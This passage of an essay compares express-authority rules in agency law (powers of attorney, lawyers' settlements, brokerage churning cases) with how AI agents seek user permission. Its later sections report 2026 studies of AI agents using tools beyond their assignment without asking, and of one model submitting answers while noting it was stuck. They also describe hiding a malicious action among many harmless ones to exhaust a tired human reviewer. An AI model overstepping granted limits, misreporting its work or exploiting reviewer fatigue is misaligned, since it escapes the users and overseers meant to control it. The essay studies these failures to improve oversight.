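The 1979 act did not mention gifts. By 2002, according to Whitton, only 20 jurisdictions had statutes that did, and the states had broadly split into two groups. One required the document to authorize gifts specifically, as Louisiana did in the Aucoin case. The other read a broad grant of authority as including gifts if the grant set no specific limits.

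An editorial board for uniform laws on trusts and estates then surveyed lawyers about what a new statute should contain. It received 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions, and more than 70% of respondents wanted agents to need express authority to make gifts. The board sent the survey mainly to specialists in probate and elder law, so the result reflects the views of people who draft these documents and see them go wrong. It is weaker evidence of what principals would choose.

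The 2006 Act went further than gifts. Under section 201(a), an agent may do any of the following only if the power of attorney expressly grants the authority, and only if no other agreement or instrument governing the property forbids it:

- Create, amend, revoke or terminate a trust during the principal's lifetime. Such a trust often determines who receives the principal's property at death.
- Make a gift.
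- Create or change rights of survivorship. If an agent adds such a right to a bank account, the surviving co-owner takes the money, whatever the principal's will provides.
- Create or change a beneficiary designation, for example on a life-insurance policy.
- Delegate the agent's authority to somebody else.
- Waive the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity, which continues to pay one spouse after the other dies.
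- Exercise fiduciary powers that the principal is allowed to delegate. A principal who is trustee of a relative's trust, for example, holds such powers for the relative's benefit.
- Disclaim property, which means refusing an inheritance or similar benefit so that it passes to someone else.

The commissioners made the last item optional because some states already let fiduciaries disclaim property. The Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) includes it and adds exercising a power of appointment, a right to decide who receives certain property.

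Several of these acts can have much the same effect as a gift, so a rule that covered only gifts would have been easy to avoid. For example, an agent who could not give away a savings account could make a friend a co-owner of the account with a right of survivorship, and the friend would receive the balance when the principal died.

The list omits some acts that French and Louisiana law treat as serious. Under the 2006 Act, a general grant of authority to do everything the principal could do allows the agent to sell or mortgage the principal's home, borrow money and settle lawsuits. Buford Aucoin could have sold Ruby's share of the house under such a grant, though he could not have given it to Spencer. A sale should at least bring in a fair price, and an agent may need the money to pay for the principal's care. If the agent's authority is too narrow, the principal may need a guardian after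 all. Whitton's *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest* (2013) describes an unavoidable tension between that risk and the risk of abuse.

### Limits that apply even after an express grant

Section 201(b) adds a default rule against agents benefiting themselves. Suppose a principal appoints a neighbour as agent and expressly authorizes gifts. Unless the document allows it, the neighbour still may not use that authority to acquire an interest in the principal's property, or to create one for anyone the neighbour has a legal duty to support.

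The default does not apply to the principal's ancestors, spouse or descendants. The commissioners wanted a wife with gift-making authority, for example, to be able to continue the couple's annual gifts to the family. But Whitton reports that most people who financially exploit older victims are close to them, usually relatives or caregivers. The exemption therefore covers part of the group that commits most of this exploitation.

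Section 217 limits the damage somewhat. Unless the document provides otherwise, an agent with authority to make gifts can give each recipient no more than the annual amount that federal law excludes from gift tax, or twice that if the principal's spouse agrees to share the gift for tax purposes. Most houses cost far more than that. Each gift must also be consistent with the principal's objectives, if the agent knows them, and otherwise with the principal's best interest. Relevant factors include the principal's future needs, taxes, eligibility for public benefits and history of making gifts.

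### The official reason, and what the form can achieve

The commissioners explained in a comment that they included section 201(a) because of "the risk those acts pose to the principal's property and estate plan". They accepted that a principal may still need an agent who can perform them, and hoped that principals would get advice before granting the authority.

In the survey, 63% of lawyers reported occasional difficulty getting banks and other third parties to accept powers of attorney, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. The Act therefore penalizes unreasonable refusals. In exchange, a bank does not have to investigate the agent or the transaction, although it may refuse if it believes in good faith that the agent lacks authority. The commissioners also justified the express-grant rule as one of the safeguards that make up for this lack of required investigation. When the principal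 cannot monitor the agent and the bank is not required to, the principal's protection depends largely on what they authorized in advance.

The Act includes an optional form that people can complete without a lawyer. It carries a warning that the listed powers could significantly reduce the principal's property or change who receives it at death, and the principal must initial each power separately. The commissioners designed this to emphasize the importance of each grant and prevent accidental ones. It probably makes accidental grants rarer, but it cannot ensure that the principal understands what "rights of survivorship" are. Whitton thinks principals and agents are unlikely to read the statutory definitions.

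### A life-insurance policy before and after dementia

Suppose Helen has a $200,000 life-insurance policy that names her sister as beneficiary. Her son Paul is her agent under the Act's form. Helen initialed the line giving him general authority over insurance, but left the line about beneficiary designations blank. Her sister has since become rich, and Paul is 90% sure that Helen would now want the money to go to his niece, Helen's granddaughter.

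Under the commissioners' 1988 model form, general authority over insurance would have let Paul make the change. The 2006 Act reversed that, so he cannot.

While Helen is competent and reachable, this requirement burdens her very little. If a wrong guess would cost $200,000, a 10% chance of error is an expected loss of $20,000, and a telephone call is practically free. A simple duty to ask would already prevent Paul from guessing, but the Act requires more than a yes on the telephone. Helen must have signed a power of attorney that grants the authority. However, Hook and Johnson note that a power of attorney may be electronic, so she could sign a short additional grant on the day Paul asks. She could also complete the insurer's form herself. Either document would leave evidence for her sister, who might otherwise suspect Paul when the policy pays out.

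Now suppose Helen has advanced dementia. Paul knows as much about her earlier wishes as before and is still 90% sure. He can ask her, and she may say yes, but her answer no longer shows that she has considered the question. She cannot make a valid new grant either. If a correct change would gain as much as a wrong one would lose, going ahead would be worth $160,000 on average, but the Act still forbids it.

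The case for forbidding the change is that the 90% is Paul's own estimate and Helen can no longer correct him. If the new beneficiary were his own daughter, he might reach 90% too easily. The insurer has no duty to investigate, and Helen's sister may learn of the change only after Helen's death. But if Paul is right, forbidding the change means his mother's real wish will probably go unfulfilled. The remaining option would be to go to court, which durable powers were supposed to avoid.

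If Helen had initialed the line about beneficiaries, Paul would have the authority but would still have to decide how to use it. The Act requires an agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent knows them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. Whitton suggests a more detailed sequence, which she and the law professor Lawrence Frolik originally developed for guardians:

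1. Follow any specific directions the person gave.
2. Without directions, rely on the person's general statements, actions and values.
3. If those give no answer, weigh the benefits and burdens for the person, with advice from others and attention to effects on people whom the person would reasonably have considered.
4. As a last resort, do whatever is best for the person alone.

The last step would give Paul almost no guidance, since Helen will be dead when the insurer pays. He would need to know something about her wishes, which he could have learned only while she could still tell him.

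Written instructions can bind an agent after circumstances have changed, so they don't fully solve the problem. Whitton describes a hypothetical client, Douglas, who lets his wife change beneficiary designations without written guidance because they have always made such decisions together. He refuses the same power to his elder son, the successor agent, who knows little about the family's finances and does not get on with his brother. An express grant lets Douglas treat his wife and son differently while he can still judge them both.

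When asking is easy, it could therefore replace advance authorization while the principal is competent and reachable. Signed approval at the time of a beneficiary change works at least as well as a grant made years earlier, provided the agent describes the change honestly. After incapacity, asking cannot replace an advance grant. A looser rule for the earlier period alone would also be hard to write, because an insurer that receives Paul's request sees the document but can't tell whether Helen is still competent.

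### Users who cannot answer an AI agent

The closest parallel to Helen is a user whose judgment declines while an AI agent continues to pay bills and move money. The user may go on answering permission prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse a particular action. Approvals would still arrive within seconds and would not necessarily show that the user no longer understood the question. The 2006 Act allows only individuals and organizations to serve as agents, so software could not fill that role. A relative with a durable power might take over the account, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

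A user who is in surgery, missing or in jail without a telephone resembles the absent people in the Act's definition of incapacity. Such a user may be fully able to decide after returning, so the AI agent is in much the same position as a ship's master. A sleeping user is a much weaker case, since a change of beneficiary can nearly always wait until morning.

A question can also be too technical for users to judge. Unlike Helen, they can ask for an explanation, consult somebody else or refuse. But if they approve what they do not understand, their approval protects them little better than hers would.

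The comparison with durable powers fails in other ways too. Paul may have to manage his mother's affairs for years, and he cannot stop paying for her care just because she can no longer answer. An AI agent can often leave a task unfinished without much harm, and a user who comes back can sometimes undo what it did. An AI agent also does not stand to inherit, although the company that built it may have its own interests. But Paul owes his mother legal duties, he must repay her losses if he violates the Act, and her relatives or caregiver can ask a court to review his conduct. Software owes no such duties and has no money of its own to repay anyone with.

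## Brokers and lawyers who can telephone the client

Lawyers and stockbrokers can usually reach their clients by telephone, and most of those clients are competent adults. Both professions still have express-authorization rules, which suggests that the rules don't exist only because principals are hard to reach. American lawyers generally need the client's own authorization to settle a case. Stockbrokers' customers can either grant authority in advance or approve each trade, and courts have had to decide how much weight to give approval from a customer who agrees to nearly everything.

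### Settling a lawsuit by telephone

A lawyer can take most steps in a lawsuit without asking the client. The American Bar Association (ABA) drafts model rules of conduct that states adopt, often with changes. Rule 1.2(a) lets a lawyer do whatever the representation impliedly authorizes, but the lawyer "shall abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter" (reprinted in *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021).

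Rule 1.4 supports this by requiring lawyers to communicate with their clients. According to an article from the State Bar of Michigan, a lawyer must pass on any settlement offer, and the client may accept it even if the lawyer thinks it is too low. A 1996 Kentucky opinion, on Leagle, quotes that state's requirement that lawyers explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions.

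These are rules of professional discipline. Agency law determines whether an unauthorized settlement binds the client. A dispute in Washington, D.C. shows how that question can arise even when lawyer and client are on the phone all day.

Brenda Makins lost her job at the city's Department of Corrections in 1997. She sued for sex discrimination and retaliation and asked, among other things, for her job back. A magistrate judge ordered a settlement conference and told the parties to attend or stay available by telephone. Makins stayed at home. Her lawyer, John Harrison, negotiated for two and a half hours, left the room with his cell phone in his hand, came back and shook hands on a deal. Makins would get $99,000, and her personnel record would read "resigned" instead of "discharged", but she would not get her job back. A few days later she refused to sign the agreement.

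According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Makins v. District of Columbia* (2002), Makins's lawyer, Harrison, testified that he called her as soon as the city agreed, told her that "the 99 was done", and heard her answer "good". Makins agreed that they had spoken three times that day but disputed what they had said. The trial judge did not decide who was right, and enforced the settlement on the ground that the city had reasonably believed Harrison had authority.

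The federal appeals court asked the D.C. Court of Appeals whether that was the law, and the local court said no in *Makins v. District of Columbia* (2004). Judge Nebeker wrote that a client who sends a lawyer to negotiate has not, by doing so, told the other side that the lawyer may conclude a deal. Opposing lawyers know that the decision belongs to the client, so they bear the risk if they rely on the lawyer's word. Neither the city nor the magistrate had heard from Makins herself, and Harrison could not create authority for himself by walking in and out with a phone. The D.C. Circuit (2004) then set aside the enforcement order and sent the case back, leaving open whether Makins had actually agreed.

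The client makes the decision because a lawyer might guess wrong. A lawyer may know exactly what a claim is worth and still not know whether the client would rather have the money or the job. But one phone call removes the need to guess, and Harrison made several. What Makins had said was still in dispute, and a rule that only told lawyers to ask would not have resolved it. The need for a record and the city's position as a third party explain the result better. The city wanted a deal it could rely on, and the court required it to get some sign of consent from Makins.

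Other reasons may contribute. Nebeker quoted a Restatement comment that the client decides because a settlement "definitively disposes of client rights", which is a reason for care as well as accuracy. Lawyers can also have their own interests. A lawyer who takes a percentage of the money gains nothing directly from a client's return to work, although the court did not suggest that Harrison had this motive.

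Judge Ruiz agreed with the result on the narrow facts but thought the majority had been too hard on the city's lawyers. Professional rules forbade them to contact Makins directly, so they had to trust what Harrison told them. She also thought that Makins's taking part in the negotiations by telephone could support a finding of apparent authority. She is right about contact, because Makins's calls with Harrison did not help lawyers who could not join them. Still, the city could have waited for a signature before treating the case as settled, or asked the magistrate to put Makins on the phone.

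Easy communication therefore made the rule easier to follow but did not make it pointless. In 1901, when clients were much harder to reach, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a lawyer's lack of power to compromise a claim under a general retainer could not "be successfully disputed", a statement the D.C. Court of Appeals later quoted. A client can also give the lawyer authority in advance or ratify a deal afterwards. *Ratifying Settlement After Firing Lawyers Still Obligates Client to Pay Contingency Fee* describes a 2025 California decision in which a client who eventually signed an unauthorized settlement owed his former lawyers more than $2.7 million in fees.

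### Two kinds of brokerage account

A settlement usually happens once in a lawsuit, but a stockbroker may propose several trades in a day. In the United States, the customer approves each trade in a non-discretionary account, while the broker chooses and makes trades without asking in a discretionary one.

The second arrangement requires express authorization. FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms, sets out the requirements in its rule *3260. Discretionary Accounts*. The customer must first authorize a named individual in writing, and the firm must accept the account in writing. The firm must also promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the account often for excessive trading.

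There are small exceptions. A customer who orders a definite number of shares in a particular company can leave the price and timing to the broker without any paperwork, but normally only until the end of that business day. A firm can also treat customers' silence as consent in one narrow case. After a merger of money market funds, for example, it may move their holdings into another fund if it has mailed them a comparison of the fees and objectives and waited at least 30 days for objections.

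The choice of account also affects what the broker owes the customer. Judge Feikens set out the difference in *Leib v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith*, District Court, E.D. Michigan (1978). In a non-discretionary account, the broker must study a stock before recommending it, explain its risks, disclose any personal interest, get approval and carry out the order properly. Those duties end when the trade is complete, so the broker need not watch the market afterwards or warn that the overall strategy is a bad one.

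A broker with discretion must also manage the account to suit the customer's needs and objectives, follow changes in the market, report each trade and explain the risks of the whole course of dealing. A customer who approves every trade therefore takes on responsibility that would otherwise fall on the broker. That seems fair if the customer really is making the decisions.

### Churning and control

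Brokers who earn a commission on each trade have a reason to recommend too many trades. Excessive trading in a customer's account to earn commissions is called churning. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Mihara v. Dean Witter & Co., Inc.* (1980), a customer who sues for churning under federal securities law must prove that the trading was excessive in light of the customer's objectives, that the broker controlled the account, and that the broker intended to defraud the customer or recklessly disregarded the customer's interests.

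One measure of excessive trading is the turnover rate, the total cost of purchases divided by the average amount invested. A rate of six a year generally suggests excess. Another measure is the cost-to-equity ratio, the return an account must earn to cover its costs. A $50,000 account that pays $10,000 a year in commissions and other expenses must gain 20% to break even. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) treats a ratio above 20% as a general sign of excess, though both thresholds can differ for customers with very cautious or very speculative aims. A customer who considers each trade separately may see nothing wrong with any of them.

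The control requirement exists because a broker should not be liable for trades that were the customer's own idea. Control is clear if the customer has formally given the broker discretion, but harder to determine if the customer kept the right to refuse trades.

Mrs. Hecht, a 77-year-old widow who had worked as a housekeeper and tutor, inherited a small fortune from her husband. She received monthly statements and a confirmation slip for each trade, and she spoke to her broker several times a week. Despite this frequent consultation, the trial judge found that the broker had taken control of her account, because she knew nothing about commodities and very little about shares. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the finding of churning in 1970.

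Samuel Mihara was a less obvious victim, a 38-year-old supervisory engineer with a master's degree and about ten years of investing experience. In January 1971 he gave Dean Witter, a brokerage firm, $30,000 to invest on the recommendations of the broker George Gracis, "subject to Mihara's approval". Gracis started him on shares in clothing and textile companies, many bought partly with borrowed money. During 1971 the account turned over 9.3 times, and Mihara kept half of his securities for 15 days or less. By May 1973 he had lost $46,464.

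Mihara had complained from April 1971 onwards, first to Gracis and then to the office manager. Dean Witter's computer, which produced a report on any account with 15 or more trades in a month, had also flagged his account in April and May of 1971, although it missed 33 transactions in March. A jury awarded him about $93,000, most of it punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit affirmed, holding that a broker has enough control if the client "routinely follows the recommendations of the broker".

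Taken literally, that would cover almost anyone who pays for advice and takes it, including Sheldon Leib, the customer in the Michigan case. Leib was an accountant who opened a non-discretionary account with $30,000 in December 1971 and gave his objectives as "growth" and "speculative". His broker suggested nearly all the stocks he bought. He ended with almost nothing after buying $298,507 worth of securities over about sixteen months and paying roughly $10,100 in commissions and interest, a third of his original deposit.

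The District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled against Leib. It considered the customer's age, education and experience; any social relationship with the broker; whether the broker had traded without approval; and how often the two discussed the account. Leib understood the market and the risks of borrowing to invest, and his relationship with the broker was purely professional. The two spoke four or five times a day, Leib read his statements, and the broker made no trade without his approval. Judge Feikens concluded that Leib controlled the account, so the pattern of trading was his own responsibility "even if excessive".

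### Could the customer have said no?

Two years after *Mihara*, the same appeals court explained that decision in a case brought by Merrill Follansbee, a Presbyterian minister with a degree in economics. In 1968 Follansbee transferred securities worth about $138,000, most of them probably from his inheritance, to a broker named Chester Bjerke. The account gained about $25,000 in its first year, and Follansbee introduced Bjerke to friends as "the boy wonder of Wall Street". In 1969 the two agreed to trade even more actively in what they expected to be a falling market. Follansbee eventually lost much of his inheritance and sued for churning.

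The trial judge in *Follansbee v. Davis, Skaggs & Co., Inc.* (1982) ruled for the customer, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in an opinion by Judge Haynsworth. He wrote that the "touchstone" was whether the customer had enough intelligence and understanding to evaluate the broker's recommendations and reject one that seemed unsuitable. *Mihara* had used the customer's habit of following advice as shorthand for that idea. So a sophisticated investor who usually takes the broker's advice still controls the account.

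Follansbee passed the test easily. He read company accounts, recorded every trade, valued his holdings each week and attended about two-thirds of the meetings of an investment seminar that Bjerke ran. He sometimes turned Bjerke down. He also misstated his tax bracket so that Bjerke would handle his $10,000 investment in a cattle-feeding partnership, which Bjerke had advised against and which later failed.

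It is less clear that Mihara would have failed the same test. He testified that he lacked a background in finance and wanted an expert to rely on, but a broker from another firm said he had a good knowledge of the stock market. Within months, he had also noticed that something was wrong. The Ninth Circuit did not say it had decided his case wrongly. A jury had heard the conflicting evidence, and another jury might reasonably have reached the opposite verdict.

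The test depends on what customers are able to do rather than what they actually do. Haynsworth quoted an earlier decision, *Carras v. Burns*, which said that a customer with enough financial understanding keeps control even while acquiescing in the broker's management. A customer who could judge the trades therefore stays in control even when giving rubber-stamp approval, meaning approval given without judging the act approved. Asking more often does not give control to a customer who could not judge them. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2002) describes a later ruling in similar terms, with wider duties for the broker only if a client's incapacity or vulnerability has effectively put the broker in charge.

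### Holding adults to what they approve

One could object that the law should hold competent adults to what they approve. Nobody forced Mihara to say yes, and he could have closed his account. If customers could disown their approvals after a loss, they could keep the profits of a risky strategy and make the broker pay when it failed. Brokers would then have good reason to refuse speculative customers, including those who knew what they were doing.

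The courts mostly accept this argument, which is why Leib and Follansbee lost. In the other cases, they answer that a customer who cannot evaluate a recommendation has not made the decision that approval is supposed to represent, and that approving individual trades does not necessarily mean approving the overall pattern. Mrs. Hecht had received slips showing exactly what she had bought and at what price, and the courts barred her from complaining about particular purchases. But the slips were "not sufficient to put her on notice" that there were too many trades. According to the appeals opinion on Justia, the trial court held that she could recover all the commissions and interest the firm had charged her.

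The second part of the answer did not help Leib. His broker never told him that his trading pattern was almost too risky to be profitable, but Feikens held that the broker did not have to, because a capable customer must work that out himself.

The regulator, FINRA, wrote the control requirement into its own rule on excessive trading in 2010. By 2018 it thought the requirement in effect asked customers "to admit that they lack sophistication", even where the broker had clearly recommended far too many trades. It also worried that the requirement could be an "unintended shield for unscrupulous brokers". In its *Comment Letter*, PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, supported removing the requirement and complained that brokers often defended heavy trading by pointing to the customer's agreement or failure to object.

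FINRA removed the requirement in 2020, when a new federal rule on advice to individuals took effect. Under the eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, a broker who recommends a series of trades must have a reasonable basis to believe that, taken together, they are not excessive and are in the customer's best interest. The rule has no exception for customers who could have refused the trades. FINRA could not change what customers must prove in fraud suits like those Mihara and Leib brought.

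The regulator still has to show that the broker recommended the trades, so a customer who came up with bad trades alone has no complaint under this rule. Responsibility now depends more on who gave the advice than on whether the customer could have judged it. Under FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, a broker can be exempt from the duty to check that advice suits a particular large institution. One condition is that the institution declares that it is exercising independent judgment, either trade by trade or for all its trades at once. This seems sensible for a pension fund with its own analysts, but an individual's signature on the same declaration would be much weaker evidence of independent judgment.

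### A user who cannot read the command

These cases concern human brokers, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy. Suppose Omar, who has never programmed, asks an AI agent to free up space on his laptop. The agent shows him a permission prompt containing a command he doesn't understand. He clicks "allow" on that prompt and on the next nineteen.

Omar is not in control under the *Follansbee* test. He can refuse any command, but he can't tell which ones he should refuse, so his twenty approvals are weak evidence that he wanted what the commands did. A programmer who could understand the commands but approved them without reading them would be in control under the test, and it would be reasonable to hold her to her approvals.

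The analogy bears only on whether Omar's approval should count as his own judgment. It does not settle who should pay if something goes wrong, because churning also requires excessive trading and a guilty state of mind, and an AI agent earns no commission on each command.

Omar might answer differently if the prompt told him, in plain English, that the command will permanently delete a backup of his photographs from March, because he can judge that. Lawyers have a similar duty to explain settlement offers. But a clearer prompt would not fully solve Mrs. Hecht's problem. If each of the twenty prompts accurately describes the deletion of one old backup, Omar may sensibly approve every one and find afterwards that he has no backups left.

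## What a question costs when an AI agent asks it

Omar's AI agent could show him twenty permission prompts in a few minutes for practically nothing. In 1876, sending a single word from St. Thomas to Rio cost about $5.25 in gold. But the price of the message is only one of the burdens of asking. AI agents nearly eliminate that price, and they shorten the wait for a reply when the user is available. They do much less to reduce the attention the user must give or the risk that the answer is wrong.

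An AI agent's question arrives instantly, but the agent must still wait for a reply if the user is asleep or in a meeting. The wait matters more if the question comes late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before it realizes that the user meant fiscal quarters. Asking at the second step would have saved that work.

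Attention is harder to save. A question takes about as long to read and consider as before, and an AI agent can ask far more of them. Fifty prompts a day at twenty seconds each would take about seventeen minutes, not counting the interruptions. When cables cost five dollars a word, presumably nobody sent a shipowner one about trivia, so the price limited how many questions principals received. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examines programming tasks, warns that excess questions can waste users' effort without improving the result.

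The number of prompts is also an incomplete measure of the burden. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested standing rules, users' reusable instructions to allow, ask about or refuse a whole class of actions. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time users spent setting them.

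Mrs. Hecht's case illustrates one drawback of asking, which is that the user may give a wrong answer. Plainer prompts should prevent some of these errors, but only if users read the prompts.

### Who can avoid the mistake most cheaply

If a question also burdens the principal, the law has to specify how much asking is expected, and from whom. The economist Rasmusen argues that much of agency law follows a single principle, which is to put the loss from a mistake on whoever could have avoided the mistake at the lowest cost. Economists call that person the least-cost avoider.

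In Rasmusen's model, an agent sometimes makes a contract that the principal would not want. This is less likely if the principal takes more care, for example by choosing a better agent or giving clearer instructions, or if the third party does, for example by asking the principal to confirm. Rasmusen mostly leaves out agents who can pay for their mistakes, because agents often have too little money or have disappeared. Ideally the principal and the third party would both be careful, but a court that simply upholds or cancels a contract gives only one of them a strong reason to be. The court does best to give that reason to the one whose care costs less.

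Two of Rasmusen's cases turn on whether someone should have checked. An art dealer bought a painting from a man who worked in a delicatessen and had no right to sell it. The dealer lost because calling one of the numbers the man had given would have revealed where he worked. In a Pennsylvania case, a lawyer named Madnick settled his client's lawsuit without authority, forged the client's signature and kept the $7,000 settlement. The lower court thought the other side should have checked with the client or had the signature notarized. The appeal court found this impractical, and Rasmusen agrees that checking was too much trouble "even in the modern age of telephone and fax", given how rarely lawyers forge signatures.

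Some of the burden of a question falls on the principal. When Antigua's ambassador to the United Nations borrowed $250,000 from an American bank, supposedly to refurbish the embassy, he put the money into a casino. A dissenting judge thought the bank should not have had to investigate, partly because foreign governments dislike inquiries about their ambassadors' authority. Rasmusen doubts that hiring an agent makes much sense if third parties confirm every transaction with the principal.

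Easier communication can move the burden from one person to another. When an owner left goods with a merchant who then sold them, American law once protected the buyer only if the owner had been careless. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial transactions, dropped that condition, perhaps because, as Rasmusen suggests, the telephone had made it easier for owners to take care.

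The principle explains a lot, but it does not settle hard cases by itself. In *Makins*, the D.C. Court of Appeals put the risk of an unauthorized settlement on the opposing side, while the Pennsylvania court protected the opposing side from Madnick's fraud. Either result is defensible, depending on how easily one thinks the opposing side could have checked whether the settlement was authorized.

Rasmusen's question is useful for AI agents, which also cannot pay for their mistakes, though he was not writing about software. The easiest precaution depends on the stage of the task. At the start, a user can often prevent a mistake by naming the right file. Later, the AI agent may find three files that fit the description, and can avoid the mistake by asking which one the user meant. If it picks one and asks only for permission to delete it, the user has to work out that other files also fit the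 description.

### An illustrative calculation

The arithmetic in the first section is based on the assumption that the principal gives a good answer. The following example uses invented values to show what happens when the answer may be bad.

Suppose there is a probability of 0.1 that a user does not want an act. The user gains 100 from the act if it is wanted and loses 1,000 if it is not. On average, acting without asking is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10. Refusing is worth 0. If the user always answers correctly, the AI agent goes ahead only when the act is wanted, so asking is worth 90 minus whatever the question costs:

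- If asking costs 95, it is worth −5. That is better than acting on a guess but worse than refusing, so a flat ban is the best policy.
- If asking costs 10, it is worth 80.
- If asking costs 0.10, it is worth 89.90.

Reducing the cost of a question from 95 to 10 adds 85 to the benefit, while reducing it again from 10 to 0.10 adds less than 10. If the first reduction resembles the change from sailing ships to the telegraph, and the second the change from telegrams to permission prompts, then most of the benefit in this example came with the telegraph.

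Now suppose the user approves every wanted act but refuses only a share *d* of the unwanted ones, called the catch rate. Ignoring the cost of the question, asking is worth 90 − 100(1 − *d*), so it beats refusing only if *d* is greater than 0.10. If the user catches nothing, the result is the same as when the AI agent acts without asking.

The middle column below applies this formula to three catch rates from an experiment covered in the next section. The last column repeats the calculation for a more serious act, where a mistake costs 10,000.

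| Catch rate | Value of asking if a mistake costs 1,000 | Value of asking if a mistake costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5 | −860 |
| 0.17 | 7 | −740 |
| 0.89 | 79 | −20 |

In the middle column, raising the catch rate from 0.17 to 0.89 is worth 72, far more than any further saving on the cost of the message. In the last column, asking is worse than a flat refusal even when the user catches 89% of unwanted acts. Asking would be better only if the user caught more than 91%.

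This is a reason to keep a strict rule for very harmful acts even if questions take no time or effort. It assumes that the user is no more careful when the stakes are higher, which may be too pessimistic, and that the chance of an unwanted act stays at 10%. If that chance were 1%, a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.17 would be good enough even for the more serious act.

### A reviewer who gets tired

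The calculation treats the catch rate as fixed, but the rate may fall as questions accumulate and people scrutinize each one less, a pattern known as approval fatigue. If so, each question makes the answers to later ones less reliable.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately difficult to judge. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score. It allows the action if the score is below a threshold and otherwise escalates it, meaning that it asks a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability is

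*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before tiring. Reliability is the probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

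Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. If the guard escalates too little, it allows some of them itself. If it escalates too much, the reviewer is tired by the time a dangerous one arrives. Safety is therefore highest somewhere in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
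|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, after 50 harmless actions, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack did not work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

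Turan assumed the decline in reliability and did not measure it in people, as the paper states. That assumption, combined with a guard that can tell at least roughly which actions are safe, produces a peak below full escalation. The percentages are even less certain because they depend on one author's judgments of which actions were dangerous, a weak guard, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes when fresh. Real reviewers make mistakes from the start, so the model probably understates how many dangerous actions get through.

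The model also omits outright refusal, since Turan's guard can only allow an action or ask about it. An express-grant rule would let the guard refuse some actions without using any of the reviewer's attention. It would also block some actions the user wants, unless the user had authorized them in advance. That could be worthwhile for actions that are seldom wanted and very harmful when unwanted.

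### Whether AI agents ask when they should

None of this helps unless the AI agent asks. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that AI agents, like the daughter in *Ping*, often fail to notice when they need to ask.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a program or rolling back a release. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran with permission prompts switched off, so only their own decision to ask or hold back could stop them.

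When the target was unclear, the AI agents asked more often, though many still guessed. Among runs in which they acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with a precisely named target to 8.6% with the vaguest description. The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an unclear target gives the AI agent an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete. A dangerous act with a clear target has no missing fact to ask about. Express-grant rules, by contrast, apply because of the kind of act. Buford Aucoin, for example, had no doubt about which house he was giving away or to whom. An AI agent that asks only when it is unsure about a detail would miss such a case.

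How often the AI agents asked also depended on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. One small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% with another. Across all combinations of model and harness, the rate ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. Most of the models were small, so stronger ones may do better.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6, in 20,160 runs. They took 48 fully specified tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the background information, or the limits on what the AI agent was allowed to do. With full instructions, the agents respected the limits in 98.7% of runs. When the instructions did not state the limits, the agents still completed 77.5% of tasks but respected the limits in only 4.7%.

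That second figure needs some care, because an agent can't be expected to follow a rule it was never given. But the tasks included tools that opened protected information or went beyond the assignment, and the agents seldom asked before using them, as a cautious assistant might have. They effectively treated a general grant as permission for whatever helped to finish the job, which is the inference that express-grant rules forbid. The 98.7% suggests that a limit usually works once someone has written it down, which is encouraging for advance instructions.

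Nobody answered the AI agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. Answers could therefore help only in runs where the agent asked a question. By this estimate, they would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the limits were missing.

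Noticing a problem and asking about it are also separate skills. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential facts from each of a set of programming and database tasks, and gave AI agents a tool for asking a simulated human about them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts. When it had to ask for them, its questions covered 61.2% of the missing facts and it solved 39.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. These drops are larger than one would expect in ordinary work, because the tasks were impossible without every missing fact.

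In 45% of one category of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. In another test, Claude had to ask its questions with only the task description, without exploring the database, and it found only 11% of the gaps. Many doubts arise only during the work, so neither a thorough interview at the start nor advance grants of permission would replace later questions.

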